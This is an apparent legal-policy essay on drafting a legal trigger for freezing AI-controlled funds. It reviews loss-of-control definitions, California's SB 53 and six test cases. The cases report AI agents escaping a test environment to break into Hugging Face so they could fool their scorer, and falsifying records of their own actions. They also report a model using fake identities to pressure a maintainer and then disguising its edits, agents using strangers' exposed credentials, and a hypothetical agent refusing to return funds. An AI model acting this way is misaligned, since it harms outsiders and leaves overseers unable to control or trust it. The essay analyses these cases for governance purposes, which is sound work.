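# Defining an AI loss-of-control event in law so that it can trigger a freeze of AI-controlled funds

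## What an emergency freeze requires, and what loss of control means

An emergency freeze is an order that stops anyone from moving a sum of money without changing who owns it. Governments already use freezes against terrorist groups and people under sanctions, and in 2022 Canada used them against protesters. Each freezing power has a trigger (lawyers also say "factual predicate"), which is the set of facts the law requires before officials may act. AI systems have recently begun to hold and spend money, and some researchers, along with at least one central bank employee, have suggested that authorities should be able to cut a dangerous system off from its funds. The obvious trigger would be loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. But researchers define loss of control very differently, mostly disagreeing over how bad the outcome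 must be and how hard it must be to reverse, and they did not write their definitions for officials who must decide within hours.

Suppose a freight company gives an AI purchasing agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own) a bank account with a spending limit and a wallet holding $1.2 million in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency. On a Saturday night, the duty manager notices that the agent has been renting servers nobody ordered. She cancels its login, which stops the bank payments, but the agent has its own copy of the wallet's secret key. By midnight, $300,000 has left the wallet in forty transfers to addresses no one at the company recognises. She calls an official whose power to order a freeze is meant only for runaway agents. Neither of them can tell whether a thief has taken the key, a software fault is repeating an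 old instruction, or the agent is now running on the rented servers and paying for them itself.

### The parts of an emergency power

Five things decide how that call ends: the trigger, the standard of proof, the certifier, the measure and the review.

A law could make either harm or behaviour the trigger for a freeze. A harm-based trigger requires a stated amount of death, injury or damage. If the amount were $1 million of damage, the official could not act at midnight, and by the time she could, only $200,000 would be left to protect. A behaviour-based trigger requires stated conduct by the AI system, such as resisting shutdown, whether or not harm has followed. If the stated conduct were "continued to move funds after its operator withdrew permission", the agent's first transfer after the login was cancelled would be enough, though the manager would still have to show that the agent, not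 a thief with a copied key, made the transfer.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that those facts are true. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point towards the event, more than a hunch but well short of showing that it probably happened. Reasonable grounds, much like probable cause in American law, requires facts that would lead a sensible and careful person to believe the event happened, even if a full hearing might find otherwise. Preponderance of the evidence requires the event to be more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence requires it to be highly probable. The manager has specific facts, so she could probably meet reasonable suspicion. She would not meet preponderance while theft and a software fault each looked as likely as a runaway agent, because each explanation would then have a one-in-three chance of being true.

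A simple calculation shows how the appropriate standard of proof depends on the losses from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *M* the loss if officials fail to freeze in a real event, and *W* the loss if they freeze in a false one. Freezing has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*). The freight company has $900,000 left to lose. If a mistaken weekend freeze would cost it and its suppliers $100,000, officials should act at any probability above 10%, which is roughly reasonable suspicion. The match is loose because courts mostly refuse to attach percentages to these standards. If the freeze lasted three months and a mistake cost $900,000, the threshold would rise to 50%, or preponderance of the evidence. Legal standards also guard against officials who want the money frozen for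 some other reason, a risk this calculation leaves out. Such an official could easily find grounds for a 10% suspicion.

The certifier is the person or body that brings the power into force by formally finding that the facts satisfy the trigger. A minister can act overnight but has political interests, while a judge is more independent but usually slower. AI adds another difficulty, because the people best able to read the system's logs tend to work for the company that built or deployed it. They may have reasons to report a loss of control, since it sounds better than negligence, or to deny one.

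The measure is the action the finding permits, such as freezing one wallet or every address the agent has ever paid, for a day or until further notice. A narrower measure makes a loose trigger more acceptable. Review happens afterwards, through a court hearing or an expiry date, and lets a drafter raise the standard of proof over time. Reasonable suspicion might be enough for the first 72 hours. After that, a judge might require a preponderance of the evidence, since investigators should have examined the servers by then.

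### Stretch and missed events

A trigger can fail in two ways. One is stretch, where the power is used on events that the drafters did not intend the trigger to cover. The other is a missed event, where the wording fails to cover an event they did intend, or covers it too late.

A definition that reads "an automated system has moved funds without its owner's permission" would cover the freight company's agent immediately. It would also cover a duplicated payroll run and any theft that uses a script, so a government could use it to freeze funds quickly in ordinary criminal cases. A narrower definition, "an AI system has copied itself to computers outside its operator's control, has resisted shutdown, and is spending funds to keep itself running", would exclude the payroll run and the theft. But on Saturday night it would also exclude the freight company's case, because nobody yet knows what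 is running on those servers.

The trade-off comes from timing. In the first hours, a runaway agent, a thief and a bug leave much the same traces, and each extra fact the trigger requires is one more that investigators must establish with little evidence. Suppose the event is real, the trigger requires three facts, and investigators have an 80% chance of establishing each one overnight. If those chances are independent, they would establish all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Dropping one fact raises that to 64% but lets in more false cases. Raising the standard of proof works like adding a fact. This is only a tendency, because a drafter who finds a fact that separates the cases better, such as a tamper-proof log showing which program signed each transfer, can reduce both false cases and missed events. Most of the difficulty is whether AI systems leave such facts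 behind and whether anyone could see them in time.

Researchers have identified both failures but have not linked them to a freeze. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that the lack of a usable definition of loss of control could encourage "crying wolf" over events that fall short of it and keep officials from recognising the early signs of a real one.

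### How an AI system comes to hold money, and who can stop it

AI-controlled funds are money or digital assets that an AI system can move without a human approving each transfer. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes two ways an agent could come to control cryptocurrency. The simpler one, in which somebody gives the agent access, also applies to ordinary money. By 2025, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google all had products that let agents buy things over existing payment networks. In these cases, the money stays in an account in a person's or company's name, and the agent has permission to draw on it.

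Cryptocurrencies run on blockchains, shared public ledgers with no account managers, and whoever has the secret key to an address can spend the funds there. An AI agent called Terminal of Truths promoted GOAT, a joke token in its wallet, until its holding was worth more than $1 million. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the riskiest arrangement for a single agent is one in which it constructs, signs and submits transactions without anyone approving each one as it happens. The key may be stored in a sealed part of a processor, built to resist extraction even when an attacker has taken over the rest of the machine. Depending on the design, the owner may be unable to get the key either.

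In the other route that Marino and Juels describe, an AI agent gets a wallet without anyone's permission. Language models have learned to use tools that their developers never taught them to use, and an agent could in principle connect to a blockchain with a common software library and create a wallet. The evaluation organisation METR treats creating a wallet as a step towards an AI system that can copy itself and survive, and one of its test tasks is to set up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. An official who wanted to freeze such a wallet would have no account holder to notify.

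It is unclear how much money AI systems control in this way, but it is probably less than the marketing suggests. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, a crypto news article on research covering more than 1,900 projects, most AI-agent crypto platforms showed no clear evidence of autonomous trading, although their tokens had a combined value of more than $3 billion.

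Who can physically stop a transfer depends on where the money sits.

| Where the money sits | Who can stop a transfer | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card account | The bank or card network, which can often reverse it too | Little, once the bank knows which account |
| Exchange account, or a wallet whose keys a company keeps | The exchange or wallet company | Some exchanges sit in countries with no regulation or hardly check their customers |
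| Stablecoin in a wallet whose key the agent holds | The issuer, by blocking the address | The agent may swap the token for another one first |
| Bitcoin or similar in a wallet whose key the agent holds | Nobody | The money becomes reachable only if it arrives at an exchange or a seller who will cooperate |

Marino and Juels note that funds in major stablecoins such as USDC and Tether can be frozen selectively, so their statement that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen is too strong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) adds that the companies behind these two tokens freeze them at the request of sanctions authorities, and that payments between agents are overwhelmingly made in stablecoins. The freight company's official therefore has a company she can ask for a freeze. If the agent had converted everything to Bitcoin before midnight, she would have no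 one to ask, and her legal power would have very little effect until the money moved somewhere with a compliance department. Allen and colleagues also ask whom the law would act on. US money transmission rules apply to the people who operate a service, and it is unclear who that would be when no human directs an agent's transactions.

The most direct proposal for using these control points is Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, which carries its authors' views and not the Bank's. Denton, who works on the Bank's payment operations, argues that financial activity is easy to measure and passes through a few large institutions that already block transactions under money-laundering and sanctions law, so withdrawing an agent's access to them could act as a kill switch. The post lists possible tools: registers of wallets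 that agents control, tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach payment services, caps on what agents may spend or buy, procedures for flagging odd transactions, and "pre-positioned denial of service powers against agents in high-risk situations". On who would certify an event, Denton suggests that a central bank could hold the powers that bear on financial stability, and mentions a new authority for AI agents as an alternative. The only trigger the post gives is "high-risk situations". Denton counts reversibility as an advantage, and lifting a freeze is certainly easier than rebuilding a data centre, but it does not undo a company's missed payroll or bring back a lost supplier.

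Other proposals would replace the official with an automatic cut-out. Allen and colleagues suggest preset spending caps, plus circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour, modelled on the trading halts stock exchanges use in a crash. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a similar device that can work on a single agent or a whole market. These devices would act quickly, but a freight company also spends unusually fast during a port strike, so a spending threshold could halt ordinary business in busy periods. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would base the legal authority for a halt on an independent registry of AI agents, whose operator owes duties to a court or regulator and can revoke an agent's entry. A judge could easily check whether an entry had been revoked, but the system works only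 for registered agents, and a runaway copy on rented servers is the least likely to be registered.

As of December 2026, no law or bill in any country appears to define a trigger specifically for freezing AI-controlled funds. Wu (2026) points out in *Where AI meets blockchain* that regulators did not anticipate software that executes financial transactions with no human involved when they wrote the rules for cryptocurrency. The nearest laws either freeze money and assume a human owner, or require AI incidents to be reported, as California's SB 53 does for what it calls a "critical safety incident".

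### What researchers mean by loss of control

A drafter who wanted to fill the gap would probably start with the research literature, but would find little agreement there. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) surveys that literature. It reports that some writers worry about a powerful system breaking out of a laboratory, others about society slowly coming to depend on AI, and others about the systems in use today. Writers also disagree about what loss of control is. At least one treats it as a harm in itself, but more often they treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. The second view is more useful for designing a freeze, because a freeze has to take effect after the dangerous state begins and before the harm occurs.

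The best-known definition is in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers scenarios in which AI systems able to do many kinds of task are no longer under the control of any person or organisation, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changes the closing phrase, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that "no clear path" left it unclear whether the definition included cases where recovery was possible but very hard and expensive. The 2026 report's wording includes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published six months after that report, keeps the older phrase.

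For a freeze, though, the new wording is if anything worse. People can see at midnight that they have no clear path to regaining control, but they find out how costly it will be only by trying. The test is also circular. If blocking a few addresses would stop the freight company's agent, then regaining control is not costly, the condition fails, and the official may not block the addresses. The power would become available at about the point where it was no longer useful. The 2026 Report distinguishes its scenarios from present-day systems that behave in unintended ways, and it judged that no system in use that February came near them, though that judgement is now ten months old in a fast-moving field. It also lists permission to initiate financial transactions among the features of a deployment that affect the risk. Access to money might therefore help make a loss of control possible, but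 a trigger built on the definition would apply only after control had been lost.

The Report was marking out a subject rather than drafting a statute, so none of this is a fault in it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 wording because it covers only catastrophes, then separates those where regaining control is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. For the first kind, Gruetzemacher recommends prevention, since planning a response would be pointless. For the second, the response depends on the cause. Accidental events, such as trading agents that drain a market of cash before anyone can step in, call for circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, while a system that works against human control calls for deliberate, authorised escalation. This is a sensible way to match measures to events, but it requires someone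 to know which event is under way. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope, remarking that the response should still function when they work poorly. An emergency team might manage that, but a certifier can't, because the certifier's whole job is to make a finding of fact.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how providers of large AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control more broadly. It refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and the loss need not be costly or lasting. "Reliably" also sets a high bar, since a system that ignores its instructions one time in a hundred is not reliable. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the Code, so the difference between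 the two texts does not come from rival camps.

On a literal reading, products already on sale meet the wording. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that deleted a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They also cite Operator, an OpenAI agent that a journalist had asked only to find the cheapest option. It made a purchase without asking for consent, contrary to its training. Denton reports a charge of $31 for a dozen eggs, with a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip. Strictly speaking, an AI system moved funds while its user could not reliably direct it. The wording also refers to shutting down "a model". A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone with a copy run it, can no longer shut that model down for good. Arguably, then, every openly published model meets the wording on the day of its release.

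Stix and colleagues give two reasons not to read the Code so broadly. First, the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", and elsewhere requires such risks to have a significant impact on the EU market and to be capable of spreading at scale. The egg incident does not meet these conditions. This is a good argument about the Code, but it does not help a drafter who copies only the definition into a freeze law, because the limits are in other provisions. Second, they argue that the scenarios in the research literature are all far larger than these incidents. This argument is weaker because of how they collected the scenarios.

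They began with 130 works chosen because they reflect on future AI progress. Forty scenarios in them fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic cost, and the estimates ran from about $30 billion up to $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction. Small incidents were never likely to turn up in such a sample. From it Stix and colleagues derive three degrees:

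- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The eggs and the deleted database belong here, and the authors would not call them loss of control at all.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until engineers pull the systems offline.
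- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The remaining four scenarios, all of them extinctions, make up this group.

The paper draws the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. That figure is an inflation-adjusted version of the $1 billion in losses a cyberattack on data had to cause to count as nationally important in a 2011 exercise by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. The paper states that none of its boundaries is exact. A $1.4 billion trigger would be a harm-based one of the most demanding sort, since it would take more than a thousand emptied wallets like the freight company's to reach it. The paper also acknowledges that loss of control can be "a creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost, and that some deviations may be early warnings of worse. The Institute for Security and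 Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and grades it up to a Level 5 at which corrective measures no longer work. A freeze is a corrective measure, so a law that waited for Level 5 would authorise it only after it had stopped being useful.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds a case that most of these definitions omit, in which people lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For example, thousands of purchasing agents could jam a payment network with orders. A trigger that required an AI system to have taken control of something would not cover this case.

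For a freeze, the more useful part of Apollo's scheme is its two underlying axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the system from doing further damage and to halt the damage already in motion. The published chart can't show an event with low severity and high persistence, because Apollo used the same cost estimate for both axes, reasoning that they were close to equivalent for the scenarios it had. The freight company's case has that combination. A loss of $300,000 is negligible on a national scale, but the agent may be very hard to switch off if it is running on servers that nobody can find. If it pays for those servers out of the wallet, blocking the wallet might be the easiest way to stop it.

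## Six test cases, beginning with the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Testing a definition on six events, two of them invented, helps show what it covers. Four are candidates for loss of control, though not equally strong ones: OpenAI's agents broke into another company, a British government test spilled onto the open internet, an agent used strangers' accounts to get computing power, and an invented treasury agent keeps its employer's money. The other two are a 2012 trading failure and an invented protest fund, and a trigger that lets officials freeze money in either of them is too broad.

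### 1. OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026)

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. It ran the tests in an environment it had meant to keep off the internet. The models got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find material about their test. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

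What each company knew at each point comes mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Knows nothing | Responders trace odd activity on the research network to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Knows nothing | Finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and takes the server offline; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
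| 11–13 July | Suffers the intrusion and cuts off the intruder's access | Does not notice |
| 16 July | Announces that an autonomous AI agent system broke in, but does not know whose; has told law enforcement | Learns of the intrusion from the announcement |
| 17 July | Still does not know | Contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Still does not know | Investigates an alert about agents inside its own systems, and sees no link |
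| 20 July | Compares evidence with OpenAI and learns the likely source | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learns the source | Names its own models |

Suppose an official had been able to freeze AI-controlled funds on 16 July. Hugging Face had already used AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and could show that software had carried out the entire attack. It did not know which model the software used, but said it could be either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without such safeguards. Both possibilities suggest a criminal using AI as a tool, but the attack came from a well-known company's own test that had gone wrong.

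The official could therefore have proved, even to a high standard, that an AI system carried out the intrusion, but not that anyone had lost control of it, because that depends on what its operator could do, and nobody knew who the operator was. She could have reached reasonable suspicion only by suspecting a runaway system in every AI-driven attack, and most such attacks presumably have a criminal behind them. The intrusion had already been reported as a crime. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear on 21 July whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, although its chief executive believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

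The two companies worked out where the intrusion came from by comparing their records. OpenAI's investigators had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server, but that alone might equally have meant that the intruder had broken into OpenAI too. A certifier who could order companies to share logs might have identified the source sooner, but on 16 July she would have had no particular reason to start with OpenAI.

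Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It could shut its agents down throughout, but for eleven days in July it did not realise that it needed to. It stopped the test soon after the alert. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work on the family of research models mainly responsible, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, so the intrusion falls outside the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition. It fits the EU Code of Practice's "reliably direct" wording fairly easily, leaving aside the Code's separate conditions about scale.

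METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) is the best evidence on the attack's scale and motive. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve honestly. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task.

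The agents were trying to pass a test, so a trigger that required an AI system to be pursuing power or trying to escape from people would miss this event. Requiring instead that a system exceed limits it had recognised would cover the event, but only someone with access to the agents' reasoning could prove that they had done so. On 16 July only OpenAI had that evidence, and it did not yet know it was involved.

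In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The examples it found were small trials, apparently aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but METR could not rule out subtler ones it had missed. It also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and it described those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the two organisations agreed on the questions. None of this undermines the main findings, which rest on a large body of messages, but they were not ready until six weeks after the attack. An official deciding overnight would have had far less evidence, and some of it could have been false.

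The agents do not appear to have held or spent any money. They worked through other people's accounts and servers, so there would have been no funds to freeze. The intrusion can test whether a trigger's wording fits and whether anyone could prove in time that it was met, but not whether a freeze would work.

### 2. Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project (July 2026)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a closely related problem in the same month. In a cybersecurity exercise, it asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in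 nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the conduct began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

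This looks like a clear example of the conduct a behaviour-based trigger describes, but several ordinary wordings would miss it. "Escaped from its test environment" would not cover it, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. "Disobeyed an instruction" would not either, because AISI had not thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or not to deceive anyone. "Acted beyond what its operator intended" does cover the case, but it lets the operator describe its own intentions after the event.

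A law would cover this incident if it used the word "affects" but not if it used "harms". AISI (2026) wrote in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, describes actions that "impacted real people and organizations", and Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. These statements are compatible, because a volunteer who had to deal with fake accounts was affected, but most courts would hesitate to call him harmed.

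A drafter might also want to require that the system knew what it was doing, to exclude innocent mistakes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows why this would be hard to apply. The researchers replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on grounds that did not hold up, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That seems right for a trigger too, because if a mistaken belief in a simulation were a defence, officials would have to settle what a model believed before they could act.

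Choosing a certifier is also awkward in this case, because AISI was the operator, although it probably has more experience of judging such behaviour than any other part of the British government.

### 3. An agent uses strangers' accounts to get computing power (May 2026)

People expect a runaway agent to need money mainly because it needs computers to run on, but it may be able to get those without paying. On 26 May 2026, agents in an OpenAI research workload found six Hugging Face access tokens (which work like passwords for software) that their owners had left exposed on the internet. The agents used these tokens to create a storage area on the site, and one agent then used a token to run a small web application on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI disclosed this in the same technical report and found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion.

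The computing power was probably worth very little, but the case matters because the agent obtained something of value from people who had not agreed to provide it. A trigger that mentions only "funds" would miss the case. Adding "or computing resources" would cover it, but might also cover much else. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also entered "a few accounts" with exposed credentials during other evaluations. If such episodes are that common, a trigger covering all of them would be a standing power rather than an emergency one.

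"Without permission" also needs a careful definition, because either the tokens' owners or OpenAI could have given permission. The owners plainly had not. OpenAI had given its agents tools and a task, but operators rarely write down whether agents may also use a password they come across. If only the operator's permission counted, a careless company could make its agents' thefts lawful, at least for the purposes of the trigger, by giving vague instructions.

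A freeze would also have done little, because an agent that takes its computing from other people doesn't need money to pay for hosting. The remedy is to revoke the access tokens it uses.

### 4. A treasury agent keeps $40 million (hypothetical)

A manufacturer lets an AI agent manage its spare cash. The agent moves $40 million in stablecoins to addresses whose keys only it holds. The treasurer twice orders it to send the money back, and its logs show that it received both orders. It does not comply, but continues its other work as usual. It spends none of the money, the company pays wages from a different account, and nobody is hurt.

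Unlike in the freight company's case, this company's records leave no doubt about who moved the money, so whether a freeze is triggered depends on the wording of the law. A harm-based trigger would probably not be met. Forty million dollars is one thirty-fifth of the $1.4 billion at which Apollo Research's scheme begins to classify an event as loss of control, and the company has arguably lost nothing so far, because it still owns the tokens and they are all still there. A court might count the loss as $40 million or as zero, depending on how the law defined damage.

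This case exactly fits "ignored its operator's order to return funds" but not "resisted shutdown", because nobody has tried to shut the agent down. The treasurer has a good reason not to try, since switching it off might make the money permanently unrecoverable if the agent holds the only copy of the keys. A law that required a failed shutdown before a freeze would push her to take that risk. If the issuer blocked the addresses, the tokens would stay where they are while the company looked for the keys.

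Ordinary law may help less than expected, because a court order to freeze assets normally needs a defendant who holds them, and the company would in effect be suing its own software. Of the six events, this one best fits an emergency freeze, and a trigger that missed it would be very hard to defend.

### 5. Knight Capital's trading software (August 2012)

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in American shares, started using an update to its order-handling software. Staff had installed the update on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, obsolete code kept sending orders because it no longer registered that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, the system made more than four million trades. Knight first put its loss at about $440 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which fined the company $12 million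 in 2013, put it at more than $460 million.

Knight is a stronger case than any of the candidates on several measures. The loss was more than ten times the sum the treasury agent moved, and people could not stop the system for 45 minutes. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made the problem worse. Any trigger based on a large loss and a system that people "cannot reliably direct or stop" would cover Knight, unless the trigger applied only to an "AI system".

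Those words would have been enough in 2012, when nobody would have called this software AI. They are weaker protection now that companies are replacing such programs with AI agents, because an agent with the same installation fault would make the same trades and would count as AI. A sturdier distinction is how the software behaved when people intervened. Knight's software never worked against the people trying to stop it, who were looking in the wrong place. The treasury agent kept the money despite an order from someone entitled to give it.

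A freeze would also have done damage. Knight had three days to pay for the shares it had bought, and it survived because investors put in $400 million that week. Freezing its accounts would have left the sellers unpaid and spread one firm's loss to many others. The better measure was to stop its orders from reaching the market, which an exchange or a broker could have done.

### 6. A protest group's donation fund (hypothetical)

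A protest group collects $2 million in small donations and lets an AI agent run the fund. The agent pays for buses, food and lawyers without seeking approval for each payment. Three organisers can pause the agent, change its instructions or empty the fund at any time, and the agent has obeyed whenever they have done so. Some of the protesters are blocking a main road, and the government wants to cut off the money.

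These funds are fully AI-controlled, so any trigger that combined AI control with a public emergency would cover the group. But this is not a loss of control, because the organisers can stop the agent and choose not to.

Two drafting errors could still let the power reach them. One is failing to specify whose orders count. If the police tell the group to stop paying for buses and the organisers leave the agent running, the agent has "continued to move funds after an order to stop", and a carelessly worded definition would treat it like the treasury agent. The order has to come from the person who operates the system, or the law becomes a way to punish operators who disagree with the police.

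The other mistake is to put the burden of proof on the people whose money it is. Suppose the organisers are anonymous, as organisers of unpopular protests often are. An official could sincerely write that she has found no human able to stop the agent. To prove her wrong, an organiser would have to demonstrate control of the fund, and so identify himself to the government he is protesting against. If the trigger is met whenever no controller can be found, organisers who stay anonymous lose the money. If the official must instead show that a controller tried to stop the agent and failed, she cannot freeze the protest fund, but she also cannot freeze the funds of a runaway agent whose operator has disappeared.

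## California's "critical safety incident"

The closest definition of an AI loss-of-control event that lawmakers have already enacted is California's "critical safety incident." *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report every such incident to the state. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition explicitly includes loss of control, and officials have already had to apply it to the Hugging Face intrusion. It would work badly as a trigger for a freeze, mainly because it nearly always requires a death, an injury or enormous damage first.

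### The four limbs

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions, which lawyers call limbs:

- The weights limb: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes a copy, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- The catastrophe limb: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The loss-of-control limb: "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
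- The deception limb: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model. But as long as nobody was injured, a thief could run a stolen frontier model for a year without creating a critical safety incident under the part of the definition that covers model weights.

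SB 53 does not define loss of control. The closest explanation is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on the bill. It describes loss of control as a model behaving harmfully while no person directly controls it. Apart from the harm, that description fits every agent that moves money without a person approving each transfer. The analysis also has a passage headed "Loss of control", which begins with a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing video game by driving in circles and ends with a warning about human extinction. This passage would give a judge very little help in determining what the legislature meant by the term.

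Whether an event qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement of death or bodily injury, which is an odd test for deciding when to freeze funds. An agent that emptied a thousand company accounts without injuring anyone would not meet the loss-of-control part of the definition, but a warehouse robot that ran on a frontier model and broke a worker's wrist might, if a court accepted that a malfunction was a loss of control. The injury need not be serious, since SB 53 uses "serious injury" elsewhere but not here.

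### Catastrophic risk

The catastrophe and deception limbs both depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which combines an amount of harm with a list of conduct. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

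- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Parts of this list would suit a freeze well. "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" describes the treasury agent that ignores its treasurer. The wording on theft uses the criminal law's idea of stealing without requiring anyone to decide whether software can commit a crime. But theft appears nowhere else in the definition, so it counts only as part of an incident on the scale of $1 billion or 50 casualties.

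The words "single incident" raise the bar further, and SB 53 does not define "incident". Suppose 26 companies each lost $40 million on the same weekend, $1.04 billion in all, because their AI treasury agents disobeyed instructions. If one faulty model update caused all 26 losses, a court might treat them as one incident. If the causes were separate, each loss would fall far below the threshold. Investigators would probably need weeks to find out which was the case.

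### Whether the harm itself must reach the threshold

The catastrophe limb covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk," but it is unclear whether that includes harm from an attack that is stopped before it becomes catastrophic. For example, an agent might attack a hospital network in a way that could easily have killed hundreds of people, but engineers disconnect it after $3 million of damage and no deaths.

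On a strict reading, the risk materialises only when the feared harm happens, which here means more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read this limb of the definition the same way in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. They count it among three limbs that require actual harm, ranging up to 50 casualties or $1 billion.

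A more lenient reading is that the risk materialised when the model carried out the attack, and that the $3 million is the harm that resulted. The grammar gives this some support, because the words "harm resulting from" would add nothing if "materialization" already meant the deaths and the damage, and courts generally try to give every word a purpose. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

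The strict reading is probably stronger, because it gives "materialization" its usual meaning and because legislators had just narrowed the definition. Neither reading would suit a freeze. Under the strict one, a certifier would have to add up $1 billion in losses before she could act. The lenient one would let her act sooner, but she would have to judge how bad an event might have been, which gives an official with other motives a lot of discretion.

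### How the definition came to wait for harm

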